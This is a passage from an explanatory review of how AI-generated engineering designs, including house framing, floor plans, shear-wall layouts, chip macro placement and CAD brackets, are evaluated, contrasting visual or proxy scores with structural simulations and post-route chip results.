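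The benchmark's load also looks too high. The US code's usual load for a living room is 40 pounds per square foot, or about 1,900 newtons per square metre. The benchmark applies 1,900 newtons to each metre of joist, which assumes that each joist supports a strip of floor one metre wide. Joists spaced 406 millimetres apart each support a strip only 406 millimetres wide, so the load should be about 780 newtons per metre. Under that load, the 4-metre joist would sag by 5.3 millimetres and pass easily. Some frames that failed the deflection test may therefore be good floors.

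### What the models built

Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model built some houses with a single script and others in stages, from foundation to roof, where each stage had to pass a basic check before the next began. (In a third procedure, the model had to rewrite the whole script if a stage failed.) The table gives results for pictures of bare frames.

| Model and procedure | Passed structural tests | Average pixel score | Passed structure and appearance |
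|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, single script | 79.2% | 0.31 | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, single script | 71.6% | 0.41 | 7.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, single script | 45.4% | 0.38 | 3.1% |
| GPT-5, in stages | 33.3% | 0.18 | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, in stages | 71.3% | 0.28 | 3.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, in stages | 78.5% | 0.31 | 4.3% |

The pixel score comes from the visual proxy described earlier and runs from 1 for identical pictures to 0 for an average error of 10 percent or more. A frame passes on appearance if it scores at least 0.6. Yang and colleagues chose that threshold partly to keep the pass rates above zero, so the 7.1 percent is useful for comparing models but means little on its own.

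GPT-5 had both the highest and the lowest structural pass rates across all conditions. Its pass rate was 79.2 percent with a single script and a visible frame, and 15.7 percent when it built in stages with the frame covered. With single scripts, the most common failures were in span and deflection, where the fault is a length or depth that is hard to judge by eye. When models built in stages, the load-path and stability tests most often failed together, which is expected because they are two versions of the same test.

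Yang and colleagues found that models often passed by building a generic, safe frame that ignored the picture. The results for houses with cladding over the frame fit this explanation. Cladding raised Claude's pass rate from 71.6 to 77.9 percent and Gemini's from 45.4 to 53.9 percent, though GPT-5's fell to 63.7 percent. They suggest instead that Claude and Gemini can infer the structure beneath the cladding. Gemini's average pixel score did rise slightly, from 0.376 to 0.394, but Claude's fell from 0.406 to 0.377, and a separate measure of how well the members matched the real ones in number, position and volume barely changed for either model. It seems more likely that Claude, at least, was falling back on a standard way to frame a house.

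### Are appearance and validity independent?

The paper's main conclusion is that structural validity and visual fidelity are "orthogonal", meaning that neither predicts the other. The data cannot establish this, because Yang and colleagues calculated pixel scores only for frames that had passed the structural tests. About one in ten of Claude's structurally sound frames also matched the picture, but someone who approves designs by eye needs to know how many of the frames that match the picture are unsound. Yang and colleagues mention in the appendix that many frames with high visual scores failed, but they give no count.

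The claim therefore rests on comparisons between models. For example, when all three models wrote single scripts, GPT-5 had the highest structural pass rate and the lowest pixel score. Across all 18 combinations of model, procedure and type of picture, however, the structural pass rate and the average pixel score have a correlation of about 0.48, so the combinations that produced more sound frames also tended to produce better likenesses. Eighteen results from three models are too few and too closely related to prove a positive link, but they are hardly evidence that there is none.

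Yang and colleagues also compare passing and failing frames on topological fidelity, a measure that combines the number of members of each type, the share placed within 30 centimetres of the right position, and the overlap in volume. With single scripts, passing and failing frames averaged 0.164 and 0.149 for Claude, 0.143 and 0.131 for GPT-5, and 0.171 and 0.175 for Gemini. The scale runs from 0 to 1, so these are all poor copies of the target houses. The comparison shows that slightly closer copies are not much more likely to stand, but it shares a weakness with the boat experiment, in which every boat floated, because it covers only a narrow range of quality. Fidelity must be strongly related to passing at the top of the scale, because every target house passed the tests and an exact copy would too.

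A close visual match is likely to be weak evidence that a frame is structurally sound, because a pixel score averages the whole picture while a structural verdict depends on the worst member. The average DreamHouse frame has 673 members. If each one independently had a 99.9 percent chance of being right, 51 percent of frames would have no faults, though nearly all of them would look almost perfect. Real faults tend to come in groups, since one wrong number in a program can misplace a whole row of joists, but a single bad member is still enough to fail a frame.

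Two further experiments suggest that working on a frame's appearance can damage or help its structure, depending on the procedure. In one, models took structurally sound frames that looked wrong and revised them up to ten times, with pictures of the frame and the target side by side. By the last attempt, 22 percent of GPT-5's frames, 26 percent of Gemini's and 32 percent of Claude's no longer passed the structural tests. In the other, models built frames in stages and saw after each stage how well they matched the target. Claude's structural pass rate rose from 71 to 78 percent and its joint pass rate from 3.1 to 9.4 percent, while Gemini's structural pass rate fell from 78.5 to 74 percent.

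None of this measures perceived feasibility. The pixel score is lower when a frame doesn't match the pictured house, so a generic frame that ignores the picture would score low even if a person found it entirely believable. Yang and colleagues did not ask anyone whether the frames looked as if they would stand.

### Newer models and AI judges

Newer models have replaced all three that Yang and colleagues tested, and nobody appears to have published DreamHouse results for the newer ones. The closest evidence is from *LMBuild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which gave 30 AI systems the names and pictures of 200 objects, including furniture and machines, and had them design buildable versions. Most of the leading commercial models, a group that included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, scored close to perfect on structural soundness, meaning that the parts formed a valid and stable assembly.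 They did much worse at including every working part, choosing the right joints, and producing something that operated in simulation. Newer models would probably make fewer of the connection errors that DreamHouse detects. It is less certain that they would also get the spans right, because LMBuild does not test objects against a building code.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Building*, did test buildings against codes. In their system, a language model proposes changes to a building's structure, and a physics engine calculates how the result would respond to gravity, wind and earthquakes. For each requirement with an upper limit, it returns a margin:

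margin = (limit − calculated value) / limit

The system accepts a design only if its smallest margin is zero or more. The 3.8-metre joist has a margin of about +0.01, and the 4-metre joist has a margin of about −0.16 without the tolerance.

Jiang and colleagues then used a language model instead of the physics engine to judge the designs, and changed nothing else. 58 percent of the designs it accepted violated the code. This directly measures false acceptance, but by an AI judge rather than a person.

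Designs that passed the physics engine's check often failed other tests. With one language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the system produced designs that met the code in 91 percent of attempts. Jiang and colleagues then ran the designs through simulations that the system had never used, based on recorded earthquakes and on wind over time, and checked them against a rule about beam proportions. Sixty-one percent of attempts passed the earthquake simulation, 70 percent passed the wind simulation, 46 percent met the beam rule, and 36 percent passed everything. The pass rate for the beam rule, which is simple geometry, was low partly because the researchers had switched off a step that enforces it.

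### Floor plans that people find realistic

Researchers who generate floor plans often ask people to judge them, unlike researchers who generate frames. *Computer-Aided Layout Generation for Building Design* (2025), a review of the field, describes the usual method, in which architects or amateurs score or rank plans that different systems produced from the same requirements. The raters are often amateurs. For *Graph2Plan* (2020), 30 graduate students in computer science compared generated and real plans side by side and chose the more plausible one.

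Lara, Milios and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Floor Plan Design with LLMs via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, recruited 40 volunteers who had never designed a floor plan. Each volunteer saw ten pairs of plans, one real and one generated, and chose the more realistic. Votes for the generated plan scored +1, votes for the real one −1, and ties 0. The average was 0.03, so the volunteers found the generated plans about as realistic as the real ones. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error is roughly ±0.1.

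The generator was trained on real plans and then with automatic rewards for connecting the right rooms and reaching the right total area. A plan with overlapping rooms received no reward. Yet 13 percent of its eight-room plans had overlapping rooms, even after software picked the best of ten attempts at each. The overlaps were so tiny that a volunteer could easily have missed them. Lara and colleagues warn that they did not check escape routes, accessibility, daylight, structure or local building codes, and that their results are not evidence that the plans comply with any code.

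Matching real plans may also be a weak standard. The real plans came from RPLAN, a collection of about 80,000 apartment plans from Asia. *Where Generated Floor Plans Stop* (Shao, 2026) cites an earlier evaluation called GreenPlanner, which found that only 37.4 percent of RPLAN plans fully complied with its rules on energy use and Chinese building codes. If that figure is roughly right, a generator could imitate the collection perfectly and still produce mostly plans that don't fully comply.

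Shao ran the same automatic checks on floor plans from four generators and two collections of real plans. The checks test whether the rooms fit together and have normal shapes, not whether the plan meets a building code. One check measures a room's "squareness", its short side divided by its long side. Shao set a minimum for each type of room so that this check would reject 5 percent of real apartments. It rejected 33.7 percent of the readable plans from a generator called House-GAN++. Redrawing the real plans at the generator's coarser resolution barely changed the gap.

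Three of Shao's generators also have realism scores, which Lara and colleagues took from an earlier study with different raters.

| Source of plans | Realism score, from people | Passed all of Shao's checks |
|---|---|---|
| House-GAN | −0.95 | 48.7% |
| House-GAN++ | −0.52 | 58.2% |
| HouseDiffusion | −0.19 | 1.1% |
| Real RPLAN apartments | 0 by definition | 91.3% |

People found HouseDiffusion's plans the most realistic, but they did by far the worst on the checks. Shao's software rejected 70 percent of them before reaching the shape checks, mainly because rooms overlapped. Two rooms overlapped in 63 percent of the plans, with a median overlap of 1.35 square metres. A drawing that draws one room over another could hide this completely, which would make the rule against overlaps a hidden constraint even though a floor plan seems to show everything.

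This comparison is suggestive at best, because it covers only three generators and the people and the software judged different plans. Shao also leaves open whether HouseDiffusion's failures come from the generator or from how it represents a plan. The checks can also be harsh on real buildings, rejecting one existing Swiss apartment because its kitchen is 1.3 metres wide and 4.57 metres long. They cannot be applied to about a fifth of the Swiss apartments because the walls do not meet at right angles.

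Compatibility, the field's standard automatic score, does no better than appearance at separating passing plans from failing ones. It counts the changes needed to turn a plan's room connections into the ones requested. For the two generators that produced nearly all the passing plans, Shao found that a passing plan had a better Compatibility score than a failing one 43 to 53 percent of the time, about what chance would give. This is unsurprising because Compatibility doesn't measure room shape, but researchers commonly report it as a measure of quality.

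None of these studies both had people rate floor plans and checked the same plans against a building code. Shao mentions a scoring model that other researchers trained on architects' ratings, but that model predicts what architects prefer and cannot identify which rule a plan breaks.

### Shear walls judged by designers and by analysis

Shear walls are stiff walls, usually of concrete in tall buildings, that resist the sideways forces of wind and earthquakes. Their positions in the floor plan determine how far the building sways and twists. *Generative AIBIM* (2023) presents a diffusion model that adds shear walls to an architect's drawing, and scores it with one "objective" and one "subjective" measure. Both use visual similarity as a proxy for design quality. The objective measure counts matching pixels. The subjective one is the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics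 of generated and real images and involves no engineers. One overlap score in the objective results is 1.10, which is clearly an error because the score is the area two shapes share divided by the total area they cover, and so cannot exceed 1.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constructing a personalized AI assistant for shear wall layout using Stable Diffusion*, collected both expert scores and structural calculations for the same designs. They used ten floor plans, with four shear-wall layouts for each. Two of the layouts came from earlier AI systems, one of them a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older type of image generator. The third came from the researchers' own assistant, based on Stable Diffusion, and the fourth was that layout after a graduate student adjusted it. Three critics, described as designers with years of experience, scored all 40 layouts from 0 to 10 for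 how reasonable they were. Structural software calculated how far each building would sway between floors and how strongly it would twist, and the researchers compared the results with three limits from the Chinese seismic code.

In the printed data, two of the 40 layouts exceed a limit, and the GAN produced both. One has a period ratio of 1.0 against a limit of 0.9, which means its resistance to twisting is too low relative to its resistance to swaying. The other has a torsional ratio of 1.5 against a limit of 1.4. The designers gave them average scores of 3.8 and 5.0, the two lowest of all 40. This is the most direct evidence here that experienced people can spot an unsound building layout, though Wang and colleagues do not point it out. If the scores were unrelated to the limits, the chance of these two layouts taking the bottom two places would be 1 in 780.

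Anyone who saw only the averages for each system would conclude the opposite, that the designers preferred the less safe system. The GAN's layouts averaged 6.8, while the assistant's averaged 5.9 before adjustment and 6.2 after, even though all 20 of the assistant's layouts were within the limits as printed. The argument that appearance and validity are orthogonal in DreamHouse relies on the same kind of comparison.

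There were very few violations, only two, and the paper does not report whether the designers saw the structural results before they scored the layouts. The designers also disagreed considerably. One layout scored 5, 9 and 5, and one designer scored two layouts that met the limits lower than either violation. Rounding is another problem, because the paper gives the two ratios to one decimal place and nine other layouts are exactly at a limit. One of these, the GAN's layout for the fifth floor plan, is at both limits and ties for the highest average score, 8.2. If its unrounded ratios are slightly over, the designers gave their top score to a layout that violates the code.

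## Chip layouts: appearance, early estimates and final results

A chip layout is a floor plan for circuit blocks. Designers start from a netlist, which lists the chip's components and the connections between them. The largest components are macros, ready-made blocks such as memories, and a chip can have hundreds of them. The smallest are standard cells, which each do a simple logical operation and can number in the millions. The work then goes in order:

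1. Designers or their software place the macros.
2. Software places the standard cells in the space that remains.
3. It builds the clock tree, the network that carries the signal keeping all parts of the chip in step.
4. It routes the wires.

Software can reliably compute a chip's timing, power and area only after the chip's wiring has been routed. The studies below use these post-route results as ground truth, though the results describe a simulated chip, not a manufactured one.

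The first step constrains all the others, but designers don't see its consequences until the end. *PlaceReasoner-Beta* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how experienced designers cope with this. They draw several candidate layouts, look for obvious faults such as narrow channels between macros, and run the slow software only on the layouts that pass. AI placement systems may try thousands of layouts, so they need a quick check too, and most use an estimate of wirelength.

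The usual estimate of wire length is half-perimeter wirelength. A net is a group of connection points, or pins, that a wire must join. For each net, the software draws the smallest upright rectangle that contains all its pins and adds the rectangle's width to its height. If a net has two macro pins at (0, 0) and (3, 1) and a standard-cell pin at (1, 4), the rectangle is 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7. The shortest possible wire also has length 7, because chip wires run only horizontally and vertically. If the net had four pins, one in each corner of the same rectangle, the estimate would still be 7, but the shortest wire would have length 10.

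The estimate for a whole chip is the sum of the estimates for its nets. Before the standard cells have positions, many researchers count only the pins on macros and the fixed pins at the chip's edge. In the example, this excludes the pin at (1, 4), which shrinks the rectangle to 3 by 1 and lowers the estimate to 4. This measure, called macro wirelength, is available immediately but omits most of the chip's connections.

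Congestion measures how many wires need to cross a region relative to the space available. Where there is too little space, the router sends wires on detours or leaves design-rule violations, such as wires too close together to manufacture.

Slack is the time a signal is allowed minus the time it takes. If the clock allows 4 nanoseconds and a signal takes 4.3, the slack is −0.3 nanoseconds. For three paths with slacks of +0.5, −0.1 and −0.3, the worst negative slack is −0.3 and the total negative slack is −0.4. A chip with negative slack cannot run reliably at its intended speed.

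### A formula for the expert eye

Experienced engineers have strong views about what a good layout looks like. Kahng, Kundu and Pramanik (2026), in *MAGE*, wrote six of their conventions down as rules for a team of AI agents that places macros:

- Put macros along the edge of the chip.
- Stack macros of matching size.
- Turn their pins towards open space.
- Keep them clear of the chip's own input and output pins.
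- Avoid leaving pockets too small to use.
- Keep the remaining free space in one compact region.

They also built a human-likeness score, which is the plain average of four numbers between 0 and 1.

| Part of the score | What the formula measures |
|---|---|
| Notch | How smooth the outline of the macros is; deep or long steps lower it |
| Whitespace | How much of its bounding rectangle each free region fills, weighted by area |
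| Pocket | The share of free space that is not in narrow or tiny leftovers |
| Alignment | Macros at the chip's edge (30%), macro edges in line (20%), corners occupied (20%), neighbours of matching size (30%) |

An L-shaped free region that fills three-quarters of its bounding rectangle, for instance, gets 0.75 for whitespace.

The human-likeness score is a visual proxy, and no panel of engineers rated the layouts. It omits two of the experts' six rules, on pin direction and on clearance from the chip's inputs and outputs. Kahng and colleagues had a human expert's layouts for three chips, and their system's layouts scored 6 percent higher than the expert's. They explain that the expert accepted a slightly uneven outline in exchange for benefits such as access to pins. The score therefore measures how strictly a layout follows some of the experts' rules, which differs somewhat from an expert's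 judgment.

Layouts with higher human-likeness scores tended to have better timing after routing. Kahng and colleagues scaled total negative slack from 0 for each chip's worst layout to 1 for its best, and compared it with the human-likeness score. The rank correlation was 0.42 (p = 0.030) and the ordinary correlation was 0.38 (p = 0.053). By the formula used for the boat experiment, a correlation of 0.38 corresponds to ordering about 62 percent of pairs correctly.

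The correlation may partly reflect the strength of one method, MAGE. The p-values imply about 27 layouts, which would fit three layouts for each of nine chips, one from MAGE and one from each of two releases of a commercial placer. MAGE had the best total slack on all nine chips, and its agents follow the rules that the score rewards. MAGE also had other advantages, such as producing up to 36 candidates per chip and keeping the best. A correlation among layouts from a single method would be better evidence that tidiness itself helps.

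Two layouts can get similar human-likeness scores even when one misses its timing by almost twice as much as the other. In one of MAGE's experiments, Kahng and colleagues removed the agents' library of earlier designs and placement knowledge. Total negative slack, which measures how far a layout misses its timing, went from −33 to −60 nanoseconds on Ariane, an open-source processor, and from −140 to −258 on another called BlackParrot, but the human-likeness score hardly changed.

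The explanation for why MAGE's layouts were faster offers better support for the conventions. Kahng and colleagues traced the slowest paths on two chips. On Ariane, the clock signal took at most 0.20 nanoseconds to arrive, compared with 0.43 in a commercial layout, and it reached different parts of the chip at more nearly the same time. These clock improvements accounted for almost all of the gain on a matched path. On BlackParrot, the critical logic was in a less crowded area, and 6,868 paths missed their deadline instead of 9,622. An engineer would hope for both effects from keeping the free space in one piece.

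Xue, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Policy as Macro Regulator Rather than Macro Placer*, had already used one of these conventions in training. Macros in the middle of a chip can split the free space into separate areas, so that wires between standard cells have to go around. Their system learned from a reward that combined shorter estimated wires with a second term,

distance to the nearest side edge + distance to the nearest top or bottom edge

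which it tried to reduce for each macro. Compared with MaskPlace, an earlier system with a similar design, the final wires were 17 percent shorter and total negative slack improved by 38 percent. The edge rule cannot take all the credit, because the new system also adjusted existing layouts where MaskPlace started from an empty chip, and that change helped on its own.

### Which way the pins face

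A macro usually has its pins along particular sides. Turning it around can leave the estimated wirelength almost unchanged but determine whether the pins face open space or the back of another macro. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a processor part that has 11 macros on a chip twice as long as it is wide. In their system, a vision-language model proposes layouts and revises them after checks. It put the macros in two groups and mirrored one group so that all the pins faced a central corridor. The routed chip had no design-rule violations, and its slowest path missed its timing target by 0.23 nanoseconds.

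A reinforcement-learning placer called ChiPFormer gave all the macros the same orientation, with pins on the outer columns facing the chip's edge or a neighbouring macro. The layout's slowest path was slightly better, at 0.21 nanoseconds late, but the layout had five violations. A third method left one macro facing the edge and had 27 times as much total negative slack as Li and colleagues' system. This third layout also wasted a large area, so the misplaced pins explain only part of the difference.

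This is one chip, and the observation about its pins comes from the researchers' own inspection. Still, an engineer can see pin direction in a layout, while wirelength may not reflect it and the MAGE score does not. The engineer can see it only if the drawing marks the pins, as the pictures in both papers do. If the drawing showed plain rectangles, pin direction would be a hidden constraint.

It is less clear whether AI systems need the picture. When Kahng and colleagues removed all visual checks from MAGE, total negative slack worsened from −33 to −109 nanoseconds on Ariane and from −140 to −222 nanoseconds on BlackParrot. The agents also inspected their work less without the checks, so the missing pictures may not be the only cause.

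When Li and colleagues removed only the pictures, total negative slack got worse on three of the four square chips with detailed results and improved on the other. Removing the system's written placement expertise instead produced figures nearly identical to those from removing the pictures on three of the four chips. That is odd for two unrelated changes and makes the comparison hard to interpret.

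Uchendu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *See it to Place it*, found that pictures made little difference to their system, VeoPlace. The system gives a vision-language model pictures of earlier layouts and their scores, the model suggests where the macros should go, and a conventional placer then works towards those suggestions. Removing the pictures, shuffling them between layouts or removing the accompanying text changed the results by less than 0.8 percent. The full system's gain over the conventional placer was only 0.5 to 4.4 percent, so a 0.8 percent change would matter on some chips, but every version beat the conventional placer on all eight chips. The experiment measured only estimated wirelength, which would barely reflect the pin directions that a picture can show.

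### Shorter wires and slower chips

An engineering proxy such as wirelength doesn't depend on human impressions, but it can still mislead. In *Benchmarking End-to-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested six placement algorithms on ChiPBench, a set of 20 circuits. The algorithms included reinforcement learning and simulated annealing, which tries random changes, keeps every one that helps and occasionally accepts one that doesn't. The researchers ran every layout through the same open-source software, OpenROAD, and compared the results with those of OpenROAD's own placer.

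Wang and colleagues found that macro wirelength was only weakly related to final wirelength, timing, power and area. Compared with OpenROAD's placer, WireMask-EA cut macro wirelength by 35 percent, but its final wires were 10 percent longer. MaskPlace had 68 percent more macro wirelength than OpenROAD's placer but slightly better total slack. An estimate that included the standard cells tracked final wirelength very well, but final wirelength was only weakly related to timing.

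Their results for one version of the Ariane processor show how far the measures can diverge.

| Placer | Macro wirelength (estimate) | Final wirelength | Total negative slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDMP | 0.83 m | 5.69 m | −1,914 ns |
| DREAMPlace | 1.11 m | 6.35 m | −690 ns |
| ChiPFormer | 1.25 m | 6.58 m | −861 ns |
| WireMask-EA | 1.12 m | 6.58 m | −329 ns |
| Simulated annealing | 1.68 m | 6.70 m | −650 ns |
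| OpenROAD | 2.69 m | 6.83 m | −597 ns |
| MaskPlace | 4.44 m | 7.85 m | −245 ns |

Ranking all seven layouts by final wirelength almost reverses their ranking by timing, with a rank correlation of −0.86. The layout with the shortest wires had the worst timing, and the one with the longest wires had the best. Wang and colleagues point out that a layout with low total wirelength can still have long delays on the few paths that limit the chip's speed. They also found that the software had inserted fewer buffers, small amplifiers that speed up slow signals, in the AutoDMP layout, which saved area and power but made the timing worse.

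ChiPBench is a limited test of macro placement. According to its own list, 12 of its 20 circuits contain no macros. Li and colleagues add that its chips are only about 30 percent full, compared with 60 to 70 percent in practice, and the extra space makes it easier for later steps to compensate for poor macro placement.

### When the estimate improves

In *EGGPlacer*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much an estimate improves as it includes more of the real process. Their placer is a diffusion model with two optional kinds of guidance. One simulates how the standard cells would settle around the macros, and the other predicts how hot the macros would get. Using both, either or neither gives four variants, which they ran on 20 circuits, three times each. They compared the variants within each circuit because larger circuits have more of every kind of wirelength, so comparing across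 circuits would produce a strong but meaningless correlation.

Macro wirelength had a rank correlation of −0.474 with final routed wirelength, with a 95 percent interval from −0.69 to −0.21, so a designer who chose the variant with the lowest macro wirelength would tend to get longer wires. The correlation rose to 0.660 when the estimate included standard cells placed by a separate program, DREAMPlace, and to 0.918 when it included cells placed by OpenROAD, the same software that later routed the chip. The OpenROAD estimate ordered 92 percent of pairs of variants correctly and identified the best variant on 18 circuits, compared with 73 percent and 8 circuits for the DREAMPlace estimate.

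The figure is negative because guidance from the standard cells made the placer leave room for them, which raised macro wirelength by 42 percent on average and cut routed wirelength by 6 percent. Zhou and colleagues therefore warn that the result may not hold for other placers and does not mean that longer macro wirelength causes shorter wires.

Their comparison of six placers nevertheless shows the same pattern. The two with the lowest average macro wirelength, ChipDiffusion and EfficientPlace, had the longest routed wires, while the two with the highest, RollPlace and EGGPlacer itself, had the shortest. This is probably because the first two were better at minimising the estimate. An estimate that can be used to separate good layouts from bad ones in an ordinary sample may no longer work once a program searches for layouts that minimise it.

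Zhou and colleagues tested only whether estimates predict wirelength, not timing, so even the 0.918 does not show that the estimate can be used to pick the faster chip.

### One processor, opposite correlations

VeoPlace, which shows a model pictures of earlier layouts, searches through 2,000 layouts per run, judging them only by an estimate of wirelength that includes the standard cells. Uchendu and colleagues therefore checked some of its results after routing. VeoPlace with DREAMPlace had the shortest final wirelength on three of four chips and the best or equal-best total slack on all four.

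The timing result is weaker than it sounds, because three of the four chips were of little use for comparing the methods. On one, most methods had no negative slack. On another, every method missed its timing targets by the same 3 nanoseconds in total. On the largest, the slowest path was about 150 nanoseconds late in every layout, and VeoPlace improved total slack over DREAMPlace alone by about 0.01%. On Ariane, the only chip that allowed a useful comparison, VeoPlace reduced total negative slack from 645 to 549 nanoseconds, averaged over three runs, although its wires were slightly longer than DREAMPlace's.

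Across the six methods in that Ariane test, shorter wires went with better timing (rank correlation 0.89). In ChiPBench, which used the same processor and the same family of routing software, the correlation was −0.86, so shorter wires went with worse timing. The wirelengths in the two studies cover similar ranges. Two placers, DREAMPlace and WireMask-EA, appear in both studies, and WireMask-EA had less than half of DREAMPlace's negative slack in ChiPBench but about three times as much in the later test. Software versions, settings and clock targets may all have contributed to the difference between the studies.

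DREAMPlace also performed very differently in the tests by Li and colleagues. It minimises estimated wirelength directly, but on the five square chips it completed, its routed wires were 37 to 97 percent longer than those from their own system, and it left at least 30,000 design-rule violations on each chip. It failed to finish routing on Ariane, whereas Uchendu and colleagues used a newer version of the program and got the shortest wires of any method on that chip. The 37 to 97 percent figure therefore applies to one particular set-up. Likewise, a correlation between an estimate and a final result applies to the layouts used to measure it and may not hold for layouts from a new generator.

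### The dispute over Google's placer

Much of this research follows from a reinforcement-learning placer that Google researchers described in *Nature* in 2021 and later named AlphaChip. It places macros one at a time and learns from a proxy cost that combines estimated wirelength, congestion and density. In 2023 Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues published their own tests of the method. One of their criticisms was that the proxy cost correlated poorly with post-route results.

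Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, reply on behalf of AlphaChip that the correlations were weak but mostly positive, and that this is normal for a signal used in training. Both sides can be right, because a weak proxy is good enough for some purposes and not for others. Suppose the proxy and the final result follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation r. A layout that is z standard deviations better than average on the proxy will then be, on average,

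r × z

standard deviations better on the final result. The best of 100 random layouts is about 2.5 standard deviations better than average on the proxy. With an r of 0.3, chosen here only for illustration, its expected final result is 0.75 standard deviations better than average, about as good as a layout that beats 77 percent of the others.

That is a real gain for a search that ends with a post-route check, but it is a poor reason to approve a layout without one, because many of the rejected layouts would have been better. The calculation also assumes that the relation stays the same at the extremes, and the results for macro wirelength give reason to doubt this.

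Most of the other objections from Goldie and colleagues concern whether the 2023 study tested their method properly. Cheng's team did not train the system on other chips first, used 26 processes to collect experience instead of the original 512, and stopped training early. The team had said that Google's released code did not support training on other chips first, which Goldie and colleagues deny. These are serious objections to the verdict on AlphaChip's performance, but they do not address the criticism of the proxy, because better training would improve the system's proxy cost without making that cost a more reliable guide to the final results.

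One objection that does bear on the proxy is that the 2023 tests used older manufacturing processes, at 45 and 12 nanometres, while AlphaChip was designed for chips below 7 nanometres. Goldie and colleagues say congestion appears at lower densities on newer chips, so the weights in the proxy cost may need adjusting for older ones.

Google also had evidence that did not depend on the proxy. In May 2020, it had an engineer rank layouts by their final metrics without knowing which method had produced them. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial placer by 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. If the methods were equally good, a result at least as lopsided as 13 to 4 in either direction would occur about 5 percent of the time, and one at least as lopsided as 15 to 1 about 0.05 percent of the time.

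This was a human judgment, but a very different one from rating a picture, because the engineer had the computed timing, power and area and had to decide which combination was best when no layout led on every measure. The blinding prevented favouritism towards Google's method. The main weakness is that outsiders cannot check the comparison, because it was internal and Goldie and colleagues say the commercial vendors' licences prohibit public comparisons.

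Google has also used AlphaChip layouts in real products, including three successive generations of its AI chips, which used 10, 15 and 25 of them respectively. This shows that its chip designers found the layouts good enough to manufacture, but it doesn't show how much worse the alternatives would have been. *Nature* investigated the criticisms and upheld the paper in 2024, adding an addendum.

Cheng's team published an updated assessment in 2025. In MAGE, Kahng and colleagues follow the evaluation procedure from both of the team's papers. On the other side, two of the original Google authors, Ebrahim Songhori and Joe Jiang, worked on VeoPlace. The two groups still use different estimates to guide their searches, but both now report timing, power and wirelength after routing.

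### An expert's layout or the shorter wires

The MAGE results include three chips with both a human expert's layout and two commercial ones. On all three, the final wires were longer in the expert's layout than in either commercial one.

| Chip | Expert's total negative slack | Commercial layouts' total negative slack |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane | −47 ns | −197 and −128 ns |
| BlackParrot | −322 ns | −356 and −842 ns |
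| MemPool | −12 ns | −1 and −9 ns |

Always choosing the expert's layout would have given the better timing in four of the six comparisons, compared with two for always choosing the layout with shorter wires. Three chips are too few to establish a rule, and the expert's layouts had worse timing in both comparisons on MemPool, the largest chip. But the expert's habits reflected information about timing that total wirelength did not.

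Across the nine chips in the main comparison, the layout with the shortest final wires never had the best total slack. The software measured those wires after routing, so poor estimates don't explain the mismatch. Even accurate wirelength was a misleading guide to speed, much as the drones' familiar shapes were to how well they would fly.

Kahng and colleagues nevertheless use wirelength to choose among MAGE's own candidates. They estimate it at an early stage of routing and call the estimate a strong proxy for final results. That may work among candidates that already follow the same placement rules, because shorter wires are then less likely to come from packing macros into the middle of the chip. Their faster layouts used about 30 percent more wire and 4 percent more power than the commercial ones, so a designer who cared more about battery life than speed could reasonably prefer the commercial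 layout.

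## Mechanical parts and devices tested by simulation

Most AI systems for mechanical design produce CAD files, which record every dimension of a part, so software can simulate the part without anyone guessing at missing details. Researchers have still mostly scored these systems by how closely the generated shape matches a reference shape. In 2025 and 2026, several groups simulated the designs instead, and some used the results to correct designs or train the models.

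### One bracket from request to verdict

Suppose someone asks for an aluminium bracket that sticks out 100 millimetres from a wall, is 40 millimetres wide, and holds 200 newtons (the weight of about 20 kilograms) at its free end. The figures are illustrative, but the steps and the pass mark come from *Physics-in-the-Loop* (Berger, Usama and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents design load-bearing parts.

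1. A language model plans the part and writes a program in CadQuery, a Python library for building solid shapes.
2. Running the program produces a solid, here a flat plate 6 millimetres thick.
3. Software turns the solid into a mesh for finite element analysis.
4. The software fixes the end at the wall and applies the 200 newtons to the free end.
5. A solver computes the stress throughout the part.
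6. The software divides the material's yield strength, the stress at which it starts to bend permanently, by the highest stress in the part. The result is the safety factor, and the part passes if it is between 2 and 5.

For a plate this simple, a textbook formula gives the highest stress:

stress = 6FL / (bt²)

Here F is the force, L the length, b the width and t the thickness. The stress in the 6-millimetre plate is 83 megapascals. If the aluminium yields at 240 megapascals, the safety factor is 2.9 and the bracket passes. A 4-millimetre plate is too weak, with a safety factor of 1.3, and an 8-millimetre plate wastes material, with a safety factor of 5.1.

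Many designs fail before a safety factor can be calculated. Berger and colleagues tested four models from Anthropic and Google on 20 kinds of loading problem, each at five sizes and five levels of force. Between 96 and 98 percent of the models' programs ran, but the software could mesh only 76 to 88 percent of the resulting solids, and the simulation finished for 81 to 87 percent. Gemini 3 Pro had a higher rate for simulation than for meshing, so each rate presumably counts only the designs that passed the previous step. If so, about 65 to 72 percent of the programs produced a stress result. The most common faults were parts that stuck out of the permitted space and pieces that did not connect.

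### A closer copy can be a worse bracket

Son and colleagues list the usual similarity scores. Intersection over union is the volume that two shapes share divided by the total volume they cover. Chamfer distance is the average squared distance from points on each shape to the nearest point on the other. The F-score depends on how many points of each shape lie within a set distance of the other.

The 6-millimetre plate is the reference for comparing two other brackets. One is the same plate with a cut 1 millimetre wide and 3 millimetres deep across its underside, next to the wall. The other is 7 millimetres thick and has no cut.

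| Bracket | Intersection over union | Safety factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 mm plate (the reference) | 1 | 2.9 | Pass |
| 6 mm plate with a cut | 0.995 | 0.7 | Fail |
| 7 mm plate | 0.86 | 3.9 | Pass |

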